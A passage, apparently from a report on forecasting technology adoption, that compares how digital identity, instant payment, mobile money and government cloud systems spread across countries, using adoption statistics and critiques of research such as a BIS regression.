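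In March 2019 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for parliament, reported that Verify had 3.6 million users. Of the people who tried to sign up, 48 per cent succeeded, compared with a forecast of 90 per cent. Nineteen services used the system, fewer than half the number the government had expected. The tax authority, whose services many adults need, kept its own login. The government closed Verify in 2023 and has since moved services to its replacement, GOV.UK One Login.

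Paying per enrolment worked in India because an operator could enrol almost anyone who turned up with a few documents. Verify's companies had to match people to records such as passports and credit files, and many people did not have enough records. Even those who succeeded could use Verify for only a few services.

In November 2010, Germany began issuing identity cards with a chip that lets holders prove who they are online. Germans must have an identity card or a passport, and most adults' cards last ten years, so the new cards replaced the old ones as they expired, without any campaign. About half of cardholders would have had one after five years.

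Few people used the chip online. At first the online function was optional, and most people chose not to switch it on. Using it also required a card reader, and few services accepted the card. In 2017 the government made the function active by default, and from around then more people could use a phone as the reader. According to the eGovernment Monitor, an annual German survey, only 14 per cent of people had used the function by 2023 and 22 per cent by 2024.

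A forecaster who counted ID cards would have considered Germany an early adopter, even though logins were low enough to suggest failure for more than a decade. By 2024, adoption looked slow rather than failed.

### Italy and Nigeria: growth after years of slow enrolment

Italy's public digital identity, SPID, also began slowly. It opened in March 2016, with private companies issuing the logins. The government hoped for 10 million users by the end of 2017, but SPID had about 5.5 million at the end of 2019.

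The number of SPID digital identities in Italy rose to about 15 million by the end of 2020 and 27 million a year later. During the pandemic, Italians needed to claim emergency payments online, and several benefits required SPID or another state digital identity. The social security agency stopped issuing its own PINs in October 2020, and public bodies had to phase out their older logins during 2021.

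Use of Italy's SPID grew as more people enrolled, because most people got one to log in to a service. Italians used it about 570 million times in 2021 and around a billion times in 2022. SPID took about five and a half years to reach half of adults, and most of that growth came in the last two years. A forecast made at the end of 2019 from SPID's record up to then would have been far too low.

Nigeria had a similar turning point. The National Identity Management Commission began enrolling people for an 11-digit National Identification Number in 2012. In 2014 it launched a national identity card that was also a payment card, but issued few. Enrolment centres were scarce, and banks, the electoral commission and other agencies ran their own registers, so many people did not urgently need the number. By late 2020 about 43 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, had a number.

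In December 2020 Nigeria's government told phone companies to block SIM cards whose owners had not linked them to a national identity number. Enrolment passed 100 million in 2023 but fell short of the target of 148 million by mid-2024 in a project funded by the World Bank and European lenders. It probably reached half of the population around the end of 2024, more than 12 years after enrolment began. These figures measure how many people hold a number, but not how often services check it.

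### Sweden's banks and the European wallet

Swedish banks built the country's main digital identity without a national target. A company they owned launched BankID in 2003. The banks already knew who their customers were, so they could issue identities to those who wanted to use online banking. Public agencies also accepted BankID. A mobile version followed around 2011, and from late 2012 people also needed it for Swish, the banks' popular payment app.

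Sweden's BankID took roughly ten years to reach half the population, much longer than Aadhaar. It now has more than 8 million users in a country of about 10.6 million, who use it to pay bills and file taxes, among other things. Use did not lag far behind enrolment, because customers got BankID for a purpose. The system also excludes people who lack a Swedish personal number or a bank willing to issue them the identity.

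The European Union is about to combine these approaches. A law that took effect in May 2024 requires each member state to offer its residents at least one digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that can hold proof of identity and documents such as a driving licence, and other member states must recognise it. Nobody has to use a wallet, but large online platforms, banks and some other firms must accept them from about the end of 2027.

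The deadline is weeks away, and countries have prepared at different speeds. Italy began adding documents to its existing government app in 2024, while Germany's government planned to launch its wallet at the start of January 2027, just after the deadline. The wallet has no adoption curve yet, and a launch by every country would show only that it is available in each one.

The EU has made its digital ID goal easier to reach. In 2021 the European Commission wanted 80 per cent of citizens to use a digital ID by 2030. Under the programme the EU adopted the next year, the goal is instead for all citizens to have access to one. Germany's experience suggests that a country could meet the second goal many years before the first.

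### Years to half reach and half use

In the table below, reach means that half of the population, or of adults where marked, holds the identity. Use means that half have proved their identity with it digitally at least once. Only Germany and India have a survey that directly tests even this low threshold. Dates for systems outside India are approximate, and "gap" means that no available count supports a figure.

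| System | Launch | Years to 50% reach | Years to 50% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar, India | September 2010 | 3.6 | Gap. More than 8 for fingerprint checks (43% of holders in 2019) |
| GOV.UK Verify, Britain | May 2016 | Never; closed in 2023 | Never |
| Electronic ID card, Germany | November 2010 | About 5 (cardholders, estimated from the ten-year card life) | More than 13 (22% in 2024) |
| SPID, Italy | March 2016 | About 5.5 (adults) | Gap. Probably soon after reach |
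| National Identification Number, Nigeria | 2012 | About 12 to 13 | Gap |
| BankID, Sweden | 2003 | About 10 | Gap. Probably soon after reach |
| EU digital identity wallet | Due by end of 2026 | Too early | Too early |

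## Instant payments: why similar systems grew at different speeds

Operators of instant payment systems count every payment, so forecasters can measure use directly. With identity systems, they often have to estimate it from enrolment. In 2025, its fifth full year, Brazil's Pix handled about 375 payments for each person in the country. FedNow, which the US central bank launched in 2023, handled one payment for every 40 Americans. Speed alone cannot explain this gap, because both systems are instant.

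### How an instant payment works

When a customer in a São Paulo bakery pays with Pix, five things happen in a few seconds:

1. The customer scans the shop's code with their own bank's app, or types in an alias such as the shop's phone number.
2. A central directory matches the alias to the shop's account.
3. The customer's bank checks the customer's identity and balance, then sends the order to the central system.
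4. The central system moves the money from the customer's bank to the shop's bank.
5. The shop's bank credits the shop and confirms the payment.

The fourth step, settlement, differs between systems. Pix and FedNow settle each payment as it arrives. In India, the banks on UPI add up what they owe one another and settle only the difference at set times. Customers do not notice, because their money arrives within seconds either way.

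Customers notice a payment system's app, but FedNow doesn't have one. It runs behind the scenes, and each bank decides whether its customers can send instant payments. In Brazil, the central bank sets guidelines for how Pix should look and work in every bank's app.

### Why the value grows with the number of users

Economists call the way existing users attract new ones a network effect. Ten users can form 45 pairs and 100 can form 4,950, but most pairs will never pay each other, so the system's value grows more slowly than the number of pairs.

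A private wallet starts with only its own customers, while a shared system starts with all the customers of its member banks, and each new bank can add millions of people at once. The largest banks have the least reason to join, since their customers can already pay one another and a shared system makes it easier for smaller rivals to compete. Governments may therefore have to make large banks join, according to *Fast payments* (Frost, Koo Wilkens and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

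Many AI tools in government lack the network effect of instant payments. A benefits office's document summariser becomes little more useful when the tax office gets one too. Adoption of instant payments may therefore rise more steeply after take-off than AI adoption would.

### Six systems at the same age

Years in the table are full calendar years after launch, so year 2 is 2022 for Pix and 2025 for FedNow. Payments per person are averaged over the whole population, including children.

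| System | Launch | Owner | Must banks join? | Payments per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster Payments, UK | 2008 | Payments industry body | No | Just over 30 in year 10 |
| Swish, Sweden | 2012 | Banks | No | 40 in year 6, about 105 in year 13 |
| UPI, India | April 2016 | Non-profit company owned by banks and payment firms | No | 27 in year 5, about 155 in year 9 |
| CoDi, Mexico | September 2019 | Central bank | Yes, except small banks | Gap |
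| Pix, Brazil | November 2020 | Central bank | Yes, large banks | 114 in year 2, about 375 in year 5 |
| FedNow, US | July 2023 | Central bank | No | 0.02 in year 2 |

The Pix figures are based on the annual totals in Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025), and the FedNow figure is based on the Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service Volume and Value Statistics* (2026). The British figure and the earlier Swedish one come from the BIS's *Fast retail payment systems* (2020). The later Swedish figure is the least certain because it is based on a total of 1.1 billion payments from *Swish*, a sales page by the payment company PPRO.

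Brazil's Pix handled nearly 14 times as many payments per person as India's UPI did at the same age. After nine years, UPI had reached less than half the payments per person that Pix reached in five. India is much poorer than Brazil, and fewer Indians had smartphones when UPI began, which explains part of the gap. In year 2, Pix was also far ahead of Australia's system, which handled about 12 payments per person.

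CoDi has no usage figure here because the usual statistic counts validated accounts, which may never make a payment. *Faster digital payments* (Aurazo, Frost and Kosse, 2024) reports 20.3 million such accounts by September 2024. In 2023 the Bank of Mexico added a second service, DiMo, which lets people pay with only a phone number and is open to non-banks. The bank would have had less reason to add DiMo if CoDi had spread as Pix did.

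FedNow handles few payments, but its volume is growing quickly. It settled 47,262 payments in 2023, 1.5 million in 2024 and 8.4 million in 2025. The Federal Reserve's *FedNow* (2026) quarterly data show almost 5 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone. FedNow's small totals do not yet mean it has failed, because UPI also started from almost nothing. In April 2016, 21 banks took part in UPI and it handled 373 payments, according to a tenth-anniversary note that TaxTMI reposted.

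### Current volumes and how to read them

UPI handled 24.72 billion payments in November 2026, 21 per cent more than a year earlier, according to figures from its operator, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), in IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). That is about 17 payments per person in India. In the first half of 2026, UPI accounted for 86.7 per cent of India's payments by number but only 9.6 per cent by value, since banks use other systems for large transfers. IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026) reports these shares from Reserve Bank of India data.

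UPI's monthly and annual totals are easy to mix up. UPI handled 241.6 billion payments in the year to March 2026, about ten times the monthly total for November 2026. In crore, the Indian unit of 10 million, the two totals are 24,162 and 2,472, so a missing digit or a missing "per month" produces a plausible but wrong number. World Trade Scanner's *India Celebrates 10 Years of UPI* puts annual and monthly totals side by side in its headline figures. Forecasters should check each total against NPCI's monthly counts, which Dataful's *Year and Month wise number of banks live on UPI* reproduces. The count for March 2026 is 22.64 billion payments.

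Research by central bankers needs the same check. Frost and colleagues give Brazil 8.7 billion instant payments in 2022, while the Brazilian central bank counts 24.0 billion Pix payments that year. Frost and colleagues also say that Brazilians make 27 instant payments per person a month, which would be more than 60 billion a year. The central bank's count for 2023 works out at about 17 per person a month. The central bank also publishes a separate report on its settlement system, but warns that the figures there exclude Pix payments between customers of the same institution.

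A new fee may soon affect UPI's adoption. NPCI planned to introduce the fee on some payments to merchants on 15 October 2026, but postponed it until after Diwali and has not set a new date.

### Reach came first in Brazil too

Pix reached half of Brazil's adults within about 13 months of its launch. In December 2021, 90 million people sent or received a Pix payment, out of an adult population of roughly 170 million. In December 2025 the figure was 148 million, or 86 per cent of adults.

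Most of the growth in Pix payments between 2021 and 2025 came from people using Pix more often. The number of users rose by 64 per cent, while annual payments rose more than eightfold, from 9.4 billion to 79.8 billion. In 2020, 85 per cent of Pix payments went from one person to another and 6 per cent from a person to a business. In 2025 the shares were 44 and 43 per cent. By the second half of 2025 Pix made up 54.7 per cent of payments in Brazil, according to central bank data in Monitor do Mercado.

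The government itself was a late adopter of Pix. Public bodies made or received 282 million Pix payments in 2025, about 0.4 per cent of the total, although the number had grown by 44 per cent in a year. The central bank says wider use would often require public bodies to change their computer systems and renegotiate contracts with the firms that handle their payments. This is the closest parallel in Pix's record to an agency adopting AI, and it shows that an agency can be slow to use a system that most of the public already uses every day.

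### Ownership, membership and existing habits

Public ownership does not distinguish the systems that grew quickly from those that grew slowly. Central banks own Pix, CoDi and FedNow. Private banks built Swish, and 91 per cent of people in a survey by the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, had used it in the past month (*Payments Report 2026*, 2026). Swish does depend partly on the state, because its payments now settle in the central bank's system.

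Compulsory membership looks like a better explanation, but it doesn't fully account for the difference either. Brazil's central bank made large banks join Pix, so most account holders could use it almost from the start. UPI had no such rule and still grew from 21 banks to 703 by March 2026. Mexico required most banks to offer CoDi, but that was not enough to make it grow quickly.

FedNow membership is voluntary. The system began with 35 institutions and had 1,725 by the first quarter of 2026, or 19.7 per cent of American banks and credit unions (Wang and Phan, 2026, *FedNow and the Development of U.S. Fast Payments*). Members have made little use of it. That quarter they used it mainly for things like payroll, car loans and property purchases, so the average payment was $99,414.

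Wang and Phan think use is low in the United States mainly because Americans already have payments that feel instant. Services such as Zelle, Venmo and Cash App show the money straight away, even if the banks settle later, so customers have little reason to ask for FedNow. RTP, a private competitor owned by large banks, has run since 2017 and is much busier than FedNow, but the two together handled only 0.12 payments per person a month in early 2026. In countries where people relied on cash, a new system offered a bigger improvement, and some of these countries overtook richer ones.

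That explanation fits Brazil and India, but not Sweden, where people already paid by card before Swish became popular. The BIS credits the growth of instant payments in Sweden and Denmark to popular phone apps. Price may also matter. Frost and colleagues put the cost to Brazilian merchants at 0.22 per cent of the value of a Pix payment, compared with 1.1 per cent for debit cards and 2.2 per cent for credit cards.

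Users' age also affects the speed of adoption. Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Demographics and Technology Diffusion* that Indian businesses with younger customers had more reason to accept mobile payments, because people's willingness to use them falls with age. In Brazil in 2025, more than 85 per cent of people between 20 and 49 paid with Pix, compared with 51 per cent of those over 60.

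### The BIS regression

Frost and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically. They used monthly data from 13 jurisdictions between April 2001 and December 2023, or 1,030 country-months in all. The places were Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Costa Rica, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, South Korea, Sweden and Thailand. For each country and month, they estimated an equation of this form:

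change in payments per person = a × (number of use cases) + b × (number of cross-border links) + c × (real-time settlement) + d × (non-banks take part) + e × (public owner) + f × (last month's change) + country effect + year effect + error

A use case is a kind of payment the system offers, such as paying a bill or a shop. A cross-border link is a connection to another country's system. The last three design features are yes-or-no variables, equal to 1 or 0.

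The country and year effects are fixed effects. The country effect controls for anything about a country that stays the same, such as its legal tradition, and the year effect controls for anything that affects every country in the same year. With both in the equation, the estimates come from changes within a country that the general trend for that year does not explain.

| Design feature | Associated rise in payments per person |
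|---|---|
| Non-banks take part | 3.5% |
| Each further use case | 2% |
| Each further cross-border link | 2% |
| Public ownership | 1.8% |
| Real-time settlement | No significant link |

The average in the sample was five payments per person a month, so 3.5 per cent is about two extra payments a year. If the effect does not accumulate, it is trivial compared with the differences between countries. But the equation explains the change from one month to the next, so the effect could accumulate. If monthly payments per person grew by an extra 0.175 each month, they would be about ten higher after five years. Frost and colleagues give the percentages without working out how they accumulate, and a forecaster should not multiply a growth rate by them.

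The results held both without the fixed effects and, in a separate check, after adjusting for each system's age, but they do not show that any of these features causes growth.

Frost and colleagues chose the 13 places because monthly counts were available. Operators of busy systems probably have more reason to publish such counts, so the sample may lean towards successful systems. It leaves out Britain, the United States and China. The 1,030 country-months are also not 1,030 separate tests, because the differences in ownership are between only 13 places. A single unusual country, such as Brazil, could shift the result.

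Growth could also be the cause, since a fast-growing system gives banks a reason to add bill payments and other countries a reason to connect to it. Some of the 2 per cent for each new use case may therefore be an effect of growth.

Frost and colleagues left compulsory membership out of their equation because they could not get the data. Brazil's system is publicly owned and large banks must join it, so the estimate for public ownership may partly reflect that requirement.

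The ownership estimate has another weakness: if a system's owner never changes, the country effect absorbs that owner's influence. Only a change in ownership during the period could reveal it. Frost and colleagues list use cases, cross-border links and non-bank participation as features that changed over time, but not ownership. A forecaster should therefore rely least on the 1.8 per cent estimate.

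### India's withdrawal of banknotes

On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's government announced that the two largest banknotes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86.4 per cent of the value of cash in circulation. New notes arrived slowly, and cash remained short until about February 2017. People could still use their bank deposits to pay electronically.

Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, used the episode to test whether a temporary shock can cause permanent adoption. Their data came from India's largest mobile wallet company, which was separate from UPI, and covered about a million shops from May 2016 to June 2017. Shops could join for free with only a phone and a bank account, so cost could not explain why so few had joined before.

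The model compares what a shop earns under each payment method. A shop that takes cash earns M. A shop that takes the wallet earns A + C × X, where X is the share of shops already using it and C is the strength of the network effect. In one numerical example, M is normally 1, A is 0.97 and C is 0.06. If no other shop uses the wallet, a shop that switches earns 0.97, less than it earns from cash, so each shop keeps taking cash. If every shop used the wallet, each would earn 1.03, so they would all be better off switching together.

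A shortage of cash lowers M. Once M falls below 0.97, a shop gains from the wallet even if it is the first to join. If more than half of shops have joined by the time cash returns, the wallet pays 1 or more and they have no reason to go back. This simplified version assumes that shops consider only today's earnings. In the full model, they also consider how many others will join later.

The model predicts that the wallet will keep its new users after the shortage, that new shops will continue to join at a faster rate, and that the effect will be larger where more shops already had it. A one-off cost of joining would explain only why existing users stayed.

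Crouzet and colleagues tested this by comparing districts. Only some banks have branches that distribute new notes, and cash was scarcer in districts where those banks held a smaller share of deposits. In districts one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage, the value of wallet payments rose 55 per cent more and the number of shops using the wallet rose 20 per cent more. Shops were still joining faster in those districts in spring 2017, when cash was plentiful again.

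The increase in payments was also about 19 per cent smaller for every 50 kilometres further a district lay from a city where the wallet was already common. This supports the network explanation if distance matters only through the network, which the researchers say they cannot test directly. Using the full model, they estimate that adoption would have been 45 per cent lower without network effects.

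In a simulated cash shortage about half as severe but twice as long, long-run adoption was about 20 per cent higher and more even across districts. A brief shock mostly helps places that already have some users, because elsewhere too few shops join before it ends.

The study does not show that withdrawing the notes was good policy. Households in the worst-hit districts cut their spending, and the researchers say their results do not account for those costs. Wallets gained most in 2016 but did not come to dominate. Prepaid instruments, the official category that includes them, made up 3.5 per cent of India's payments in the first half of 2026. The shock may have helped make digital payment normal, but UPI, which was seven months old at the time, later took most of the market. Forecasters who correctly predict a shock can therefore still misjudge which system will benefit.

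### The pandemic

Covid-19 probably sped up instant payments as well, but the evidence is much weaker. The pandemic reached every country at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group to compare. The BIS regression cannot measure any effect the pandemic had on all 13 places at once, because the year effects absorb it.

Frost and colleagues say that the pandemic accelerated the move to digital payments and that some governments sent emergency benefits through instant payment systems. Pix launched eight months into the pandemic, when many Brazilians had a reason to avoid handling cash. Peru launched its system in the same month, and instant payments there rose from six per adult in 2020 to 157 in 2023. But Peru's central bank also ordered the two largest wallets to accept each other's payments in 2022, so the pandemic and the order are both possible causes of the growth, and there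 may be others.

Mexico's experience suggests that the pandemic alone was not enough to speed up adoption. CoDi had been open for about six months when the pandemic began, yet it still needed a second service alongside it in 2023. Italy's digital identity, by contrast, nearly tripled its users in 2020, when people needed it to claim emergency payments. A shock seems to matter most when the system is ready and people have a specific use for it. Forecasters cannot know when the next shock will come, but they can give some probability to growth much faster than the recent trend.

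## Mobile money: take-off in some countries, failure in others

Instant payment systems connect existing bank accounts, but mobile money began with people who mostly had no account, so each service had to find its own customers and give them somewhere to deposit and withdraw cash. In some countries it reached most adults, and in others hardly anyone used it. Its history can help forecasters judge how long to wait before calling a new system a failure.

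### How agents turn cash into phone money

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, counts a service as mobile money only if people without a bank account can use it and it has agents outside bank branches and cash machines (Storchi 2026, *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026*). A phone app for an ordinary bank account does not count.

An agent is often a small shop. A worker in a city who wants to send money to parents in a village would use two agents:

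1. The worker gives cash to a nearby agent, who moves the same amount of electronic money from the agent's own balance to the worker's phone account.
2. The worker sends the electronic money to the parents' phone.
3. The parents send it to an agent in or near the village, who gives them cash.

A bank usually holds the funds behind the electronic money. Agents earn money from each transaction, so they need enough customers to make the work worthwhile, and customers need an agent close by. Agents also need to hold both cash and electronic money. In Kenya they topped up one or the other almost daily (Suri, Aker and colleagues, 2023, *Mobile Money*).

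### M-Pesa in Kenya

M-Pesa started as a pilot for microfinance clients in October 2005, with a grant from the British government. After listening to customers, Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, changed it into a way to send money to family and friends. It launched the service nationally in March 2007.

The economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri surveyed households across much of Kenya between 2008 and 2014. About 43 per cent of households had an M-Pesa user in 2008 and about 70 per cent in 2009, so M-Pesa probably reached half of households about two years after launch. By 2014 the share was 97 per cent.

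These figures count a household as soon as one member joins, so they are higher than figures for individuals. Suri and colleagues report that 67 per cent of Kenyan adults had a mobile money account in 2021. The World Bank's *The Little Data Book on Financial Inclusion* (2025), which reports the results of its Findex survey, gives 87.5 per cent for 2024.

Agents spread quickly too. In early 2008 Kenya had about 3,000 M-Pesa agents and fewer than 1,000 bank branches. The average distance to the nearest mobile money agent fell from 4.9 km in 2007 to 1.9 km in 2011 and 1.4 km in 2015, when the nearest bank branch was still 6 km away.

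Kenya had several advantages at once. Many people sent money home, the alternatives were poor, and Safaricom had about two-thirds of the country's phone customers. The central bank let M-Pesa start without electronic money regulations, which it wrote only in 2013. Heyer and Mas (2009) suggested in *Seeking Fertile Grounds for Mobile Money* that this combination might be fairly unique. A forecaster who relied on M-Pesa alone to predict adoption in other countries would usually have been far too optimistic.

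### Registered and active accounts

Operators tend to announce their number of registered accounts, which is the mobile money equivalent of reach. An account is active if someone has used it recently, usually within the past 30 days. In early 2014 Kenya had about 102 registered accounts for every 100 adults, but only about 48 active ones.

Storchi counts 2.3 billion registered mobile money accounts worldwide in 2025, of which 593 million (25.7 per cent) were active. The active share was much lower in some of the countries where mobile money did badly. In October 2013, Nigeria had 6.9 million registered users, of whom only 430,000 (about 6 per cent) were active.

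Many people have accounts with more than one provider, so an idle account doesn't always mean that its owner has stopped using mobile money. In the GSMA's 2025 consumer survey, 97 per cent of Kenyan men had a mobile money account and 95 per cent had used mobile money in the past 30 days. For women the figures were 96 and 92 per cent. Most idle accounts in Kenya therefore probably belong to people who use another account.

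It can be hard to get people who have signed up for mobile money to use it. Suri and colleagues describe an experiment in the Gambia in which researchers offered discounts on withdrawals to people who had mobile money but had never used it. The discounts made people more aware of the service, but they did not use it more.

### Evans and Pirchio's 22 countries

The most useful comparison of successes and failures is by Evans and Pirchio (2015), in *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite in Some Developing Countries*. They studied 22 developing countries, 14 of them in Africa, and sorted them by how mobile money had grown:

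- Strong take-off (8): Bangladesh, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Rwanda, Somaliland, Tanzania, Uganda and Zimbabwe.
- Weak take-off (3): Ghana, Pakistan and the Philippines.
- Failure (8): Burkina Faso, Haiti, India, Indonesia, Madagascar, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa.
- No verdict (3): the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sri Lanka, where it was too soon to judge, and Paraguay, where there was too little information.

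They deliberately picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so 8 in 22 is not a base rate for success.

| Measure | Strong take-off | Weak take-off | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to take-off | 17 months | 16 months | None after a median of 63 months |
| Median agents per 10,000 adults | 27.6 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Median GDP per person | $1,007 | $1,871 | $2,296 |
| Countries with light regulation | 7 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 8 |

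Evans and Pirchio dated take-off to the month when a country's growth curve bent sharply upwards. They preferred to measure transactions or active users, but for most countries they had data only on registered users. Some dates are therefore rough, and some may reflect a rush of sign-ups rather than a rise in use.

The verdicts are also judgments, and a few rest on thin evidence. In Burkina Faso, the researchers knew that one provider had 60,000 registered users after two years. They found no figures for the other, Airtel, and took this as a bad sign because companies tend to publicise good news.

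The number of agents is a weaker guide to success than it appears in the table. Evans and Pirchio measured it when services were at different ages in different countries, and they say it cannot show that agents cause success, because agents go where there are customers. Kenya had 2.7 agents per 10,000 adults after M-Pesa's first year, the same as the median for the failures, so the agent count at that point gave no reason to expect success.

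### Critical mass and the claim that take-off comes quickly

Evans and Pirchio explain the results by critical mass, the point at which a service attracts new users much faster than it loses existing ones. Early users leave if they find too few people to pay or too few agents, and their departure makes the service less useful to those who remain. A service that stays below critical mass therefore shrinks or remains small.

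There is some direct evidence that people use mobile money more when those around them have it. In an experiment in Mozambique described by Suri and colleagues, researchers gave 200 farmers access to accounts. For some of the farmers, they also gave accounts to their two closest farming friends, and those farmers and their friends used mobile money more.

Evans and Pirchio conclude that take-off and explosive growth happen "quickly or not at all". There is a theoretical reason to expect this, since early users will not wait forever. But three of the eight strong successes in their own data took more than two years. Rwanda needed 29 to 35 months, Tanzania at least 36 and Côte d'Ivoire 45, while Zimbabwe took 2 months, Uganda 10 and Kenya 11.

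Some of the failures were also young. Mobile money had been running for 36 months in Mexico and 47 in Haiti and Nigeria, not clearly longer than the slowest successes had needed to take off. These cases were censored, in the statistical sense that take-off might have come after the data ended.

### Why regulation went with failure

Evans and Pirchio consider their finding on regulation the strongest. Light regulation let phone companies run mobile money with few conditions, usually with a bank holding the funds. Heavy regulation typically made banks take the lead, and often added strict identity checks and limits on who could be an agent. In South Africa only banks could issue electronic money. Nigeria let phone companies run a service only as a bank's partner. Indonesia did not let banks offer financial services through agents.

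They argue that a new mobile money service already has to attract senders, receivers and agents at once, and that extra burdens can be enough to stop it.

Bangladesh and Burkina Faso are the two exceptions. Bangladesh required banks to lead, but mobile money still took off there, mainly through bKash, a service backed by BRAC Bank that worked with several phone companies. Mobile money failed in Burkina Faso despite light rules.

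Poverty could explain part of the pattern. People in poorer countries had fewer other ways to send money, so mobile money was worth more to them. Their governments may also have regulated lightly because they had few banks to rely on. Evans and Pirchio say they cannot separate the two explanations.

Sri Lanka's experience suggests that light rules are not enough for mobile money to take off. Banks led mobile money there from 2007, without success. After the central bank let other companies in, the phone company Dialog launched a service in June 2012 and signed up a million people in a year. Sri Lanka soon had 11.4 agents per 10,000 adults, four times as many as Kenya had when its service was the same age. But in the GSMA's 2025 survey, only 8 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women had a mobile money account. More than two-thirds of Sri Lankan adults already had a bank account in 2011, so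 mobile money may have had little to offer them.

### What happened after 2015

The table compares the figures that Evans and Pirchio had with the GSMA's 2025 survey. Kenya is there as a benchmark.

| Country | Verdict in 2015 | Registered accounts per 100 adults, 2013–14 | Adults with an account, 2025 (men / women) | Adults who used it in the past 30 days, 2025 (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
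| Kenya | Strong | 102 | 97% / 96% | 95% / 92% |
| Ghana | Weak | 36 | 94% / 92% | 84% / 82% |
| Pakistan | Weak | 4 | 35% / 13% | 28% / 8% |
| Nigeria | Failed | 8 | 61% / 46% | 57% / 42% |
| India | Failed | Not reported | 24% / 10% | 20% / 6% |

Ghana has nearly caught up with Kenya. In the World Bank's survey, which gives lower figures than the GSMA's, 78.3 per cent of Ghanaian adults had a mobile money account in 2024. In 2014 only about 6 per cent of adults actively used the leading service. At the time, Ghana required banks to lead mobile money services and banned exclusive partnerships between a bank and a phone company. Its central bank replaced those rules in 2015 and let phone companies run mobile money through subsidiaries.

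The total value of mobile money transactions in Ghana also kept rising, at least before adjusting for inflation, despite a tax on electronic transfers that the government introduced at 1.5 per cent in May 2022 and repealed in April 2025. Some people told surveyors that they used mobile money less because of the tax.

Mobile money took much longer to spread in Nigeria, where only 9 per cent of adults had an account in 2021, ten years after the first launch. By then the government had made it easier to become an agent and easier for companies other than banks to enter the market. Registered agents rose from 83,500 in 2018 to 1.3 million in 2022. Use grew later, and in the GSMA's survey the share of women with an account rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent in 2025. Part of that jump may be survey error, but even the 2024 figure would have looked unlikely in 2015.

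Burkina Faso, which had light rules but was classed as a failure, now ranks in the top category of the GSMA's index of how widespread mobile money is. It had the same electronic money regulations as Côte d'Ivoire because the two countries share a central bank. The rules may have worked in both countries, but more slowly in Burkina Faso.

The verdicts on Pakistan and India have held up better. The World Bank found that 18.4 per cent of Pakistani adults had an account in 2024, 15 years after launch. Far fewer women than men have accounts there, and 39 per cent of the women who knew about mobile money but had no account said their family disapproved. In the Philippines, the third weak case, 28.8 per cent of adults had an account by 2024, 20 years after launch.

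In India, account ownership has not grown since 2023. Enormous numbers of Indians pay by phone, but they use UPI, which connects ordinary bank accounts and so falls outside the GSMA's definition of mobile money. Someone who correctly forecast that mobile money would stay small in India would have been badly wrong to conclude that few Indians would pay by phone.

Of the 11 countries that Evans and Pirchio judged weak or failed, at least three (Ghana, Nigeria and Burkina Faso) have reached wide use of mobile money within about a decade. The number may be higher, since this count includes only countries with recent evidence of wide use.

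Mobile money can take off late in a country, because a government can change the rules and a new provider can start again with new customers. "Quickly or not at all" is a poor rule for whole countries, though it may still be a fair description of a single service under fixed rules, because its early users drift away. AI use could also take off late in a ministry where hardly anyone uses the first tools. A forecaster should leave some probability for a late take-off, and raise it when the rules or the supplier change.

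## Government cloud: how agencies adopt shared computing

Government cloud spreads from agency to agency, whereas mobile money needed millions of customers before it became useful. The limits agencies face, such as tight budgets and old software, also apply to back-office AI. AI tools often need the same security approval, since vendors sell many of them as cloud services.

The United States, Britain and Japan have each pushed public bodies towards cloud computing with a policy issued on a known date. Japan's record is the most useful for estimating how long adoption takes, because its government counted how many systems met a deadline.

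### The United States: more approvals, little data on use

The White House launched its Cloud First policy in February 2011. Its *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy* required agencies to evaluate safe cloud options before making new investments. Agencies estimated that $20 billion of the government's $80 billion in annual IT spending could move to the cloud. According to Nextgov's *Cloud efforts to get 25 percent of IT spending* (2011), each agency had 18 months to move three services. A forecaster can learn little from that deadline, because an agency could meet it by moving its email and two small websites.

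Agencies expected to spend just over $2 billion on cloud services in the 2016 fiscal year, according to *IT Infrastructure Modernization* by the CIO Council, a body of federal technology chiefs. That was about a tenth of the $20 billion estimated in 2011. The council partly blamed procurement rules written for large, long-term purchases, which do not always suit a service that lets an agency buy a little more capacity when it needs it. The comparison is rough because the 2011 estimate was of what could move to the cloud and had no date attached. The 2016 figure is also ten years old, so it is no guide to current spending.

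Security approval has a better record. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services so that agencies can reuse one assessment. It began in 2011, but Congress did not authorise it until late 2022 (Nextgov, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025).

| Fiscal year (October to September) | Packages vendors submitted | Services FedRAMP authorised |
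|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 67 | Gap |
| 2024 | Gap (no more than 67) | 49 |
| 2025 | 69 by the end of July | 144 |

The 2024 figure comes from FedScoop and the 2025 total from FedRAMP's own history. For July 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which runs the programme, announced 114 authorisations, while FedRAMP (2025) counted 118, probably because GSA listed four pilot approvals separately.

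FedRAMP authorised far more services in 2025 than vendors submitted, so at least 45 of the packages it approved by July must have arrived in earlier years. Part of the jump in authorisations therefore came from clearing a backlog. Reviews had also become faster, and by June 2025 authorisation took 30 days or less from submission (FedRAMP, 2025).

The programme's redesign, FedRAMP 20x, explains less of the jump. GSA announced it in March 2025 to replace much of the paperwork with automated checks, but by July it had produced only the four pilot approvals. A second pilot, open to AI and other products, drew 14 qualifying submissions. That pilot's first approvals came on 6 March 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), and six more vendors had been approved by late April.

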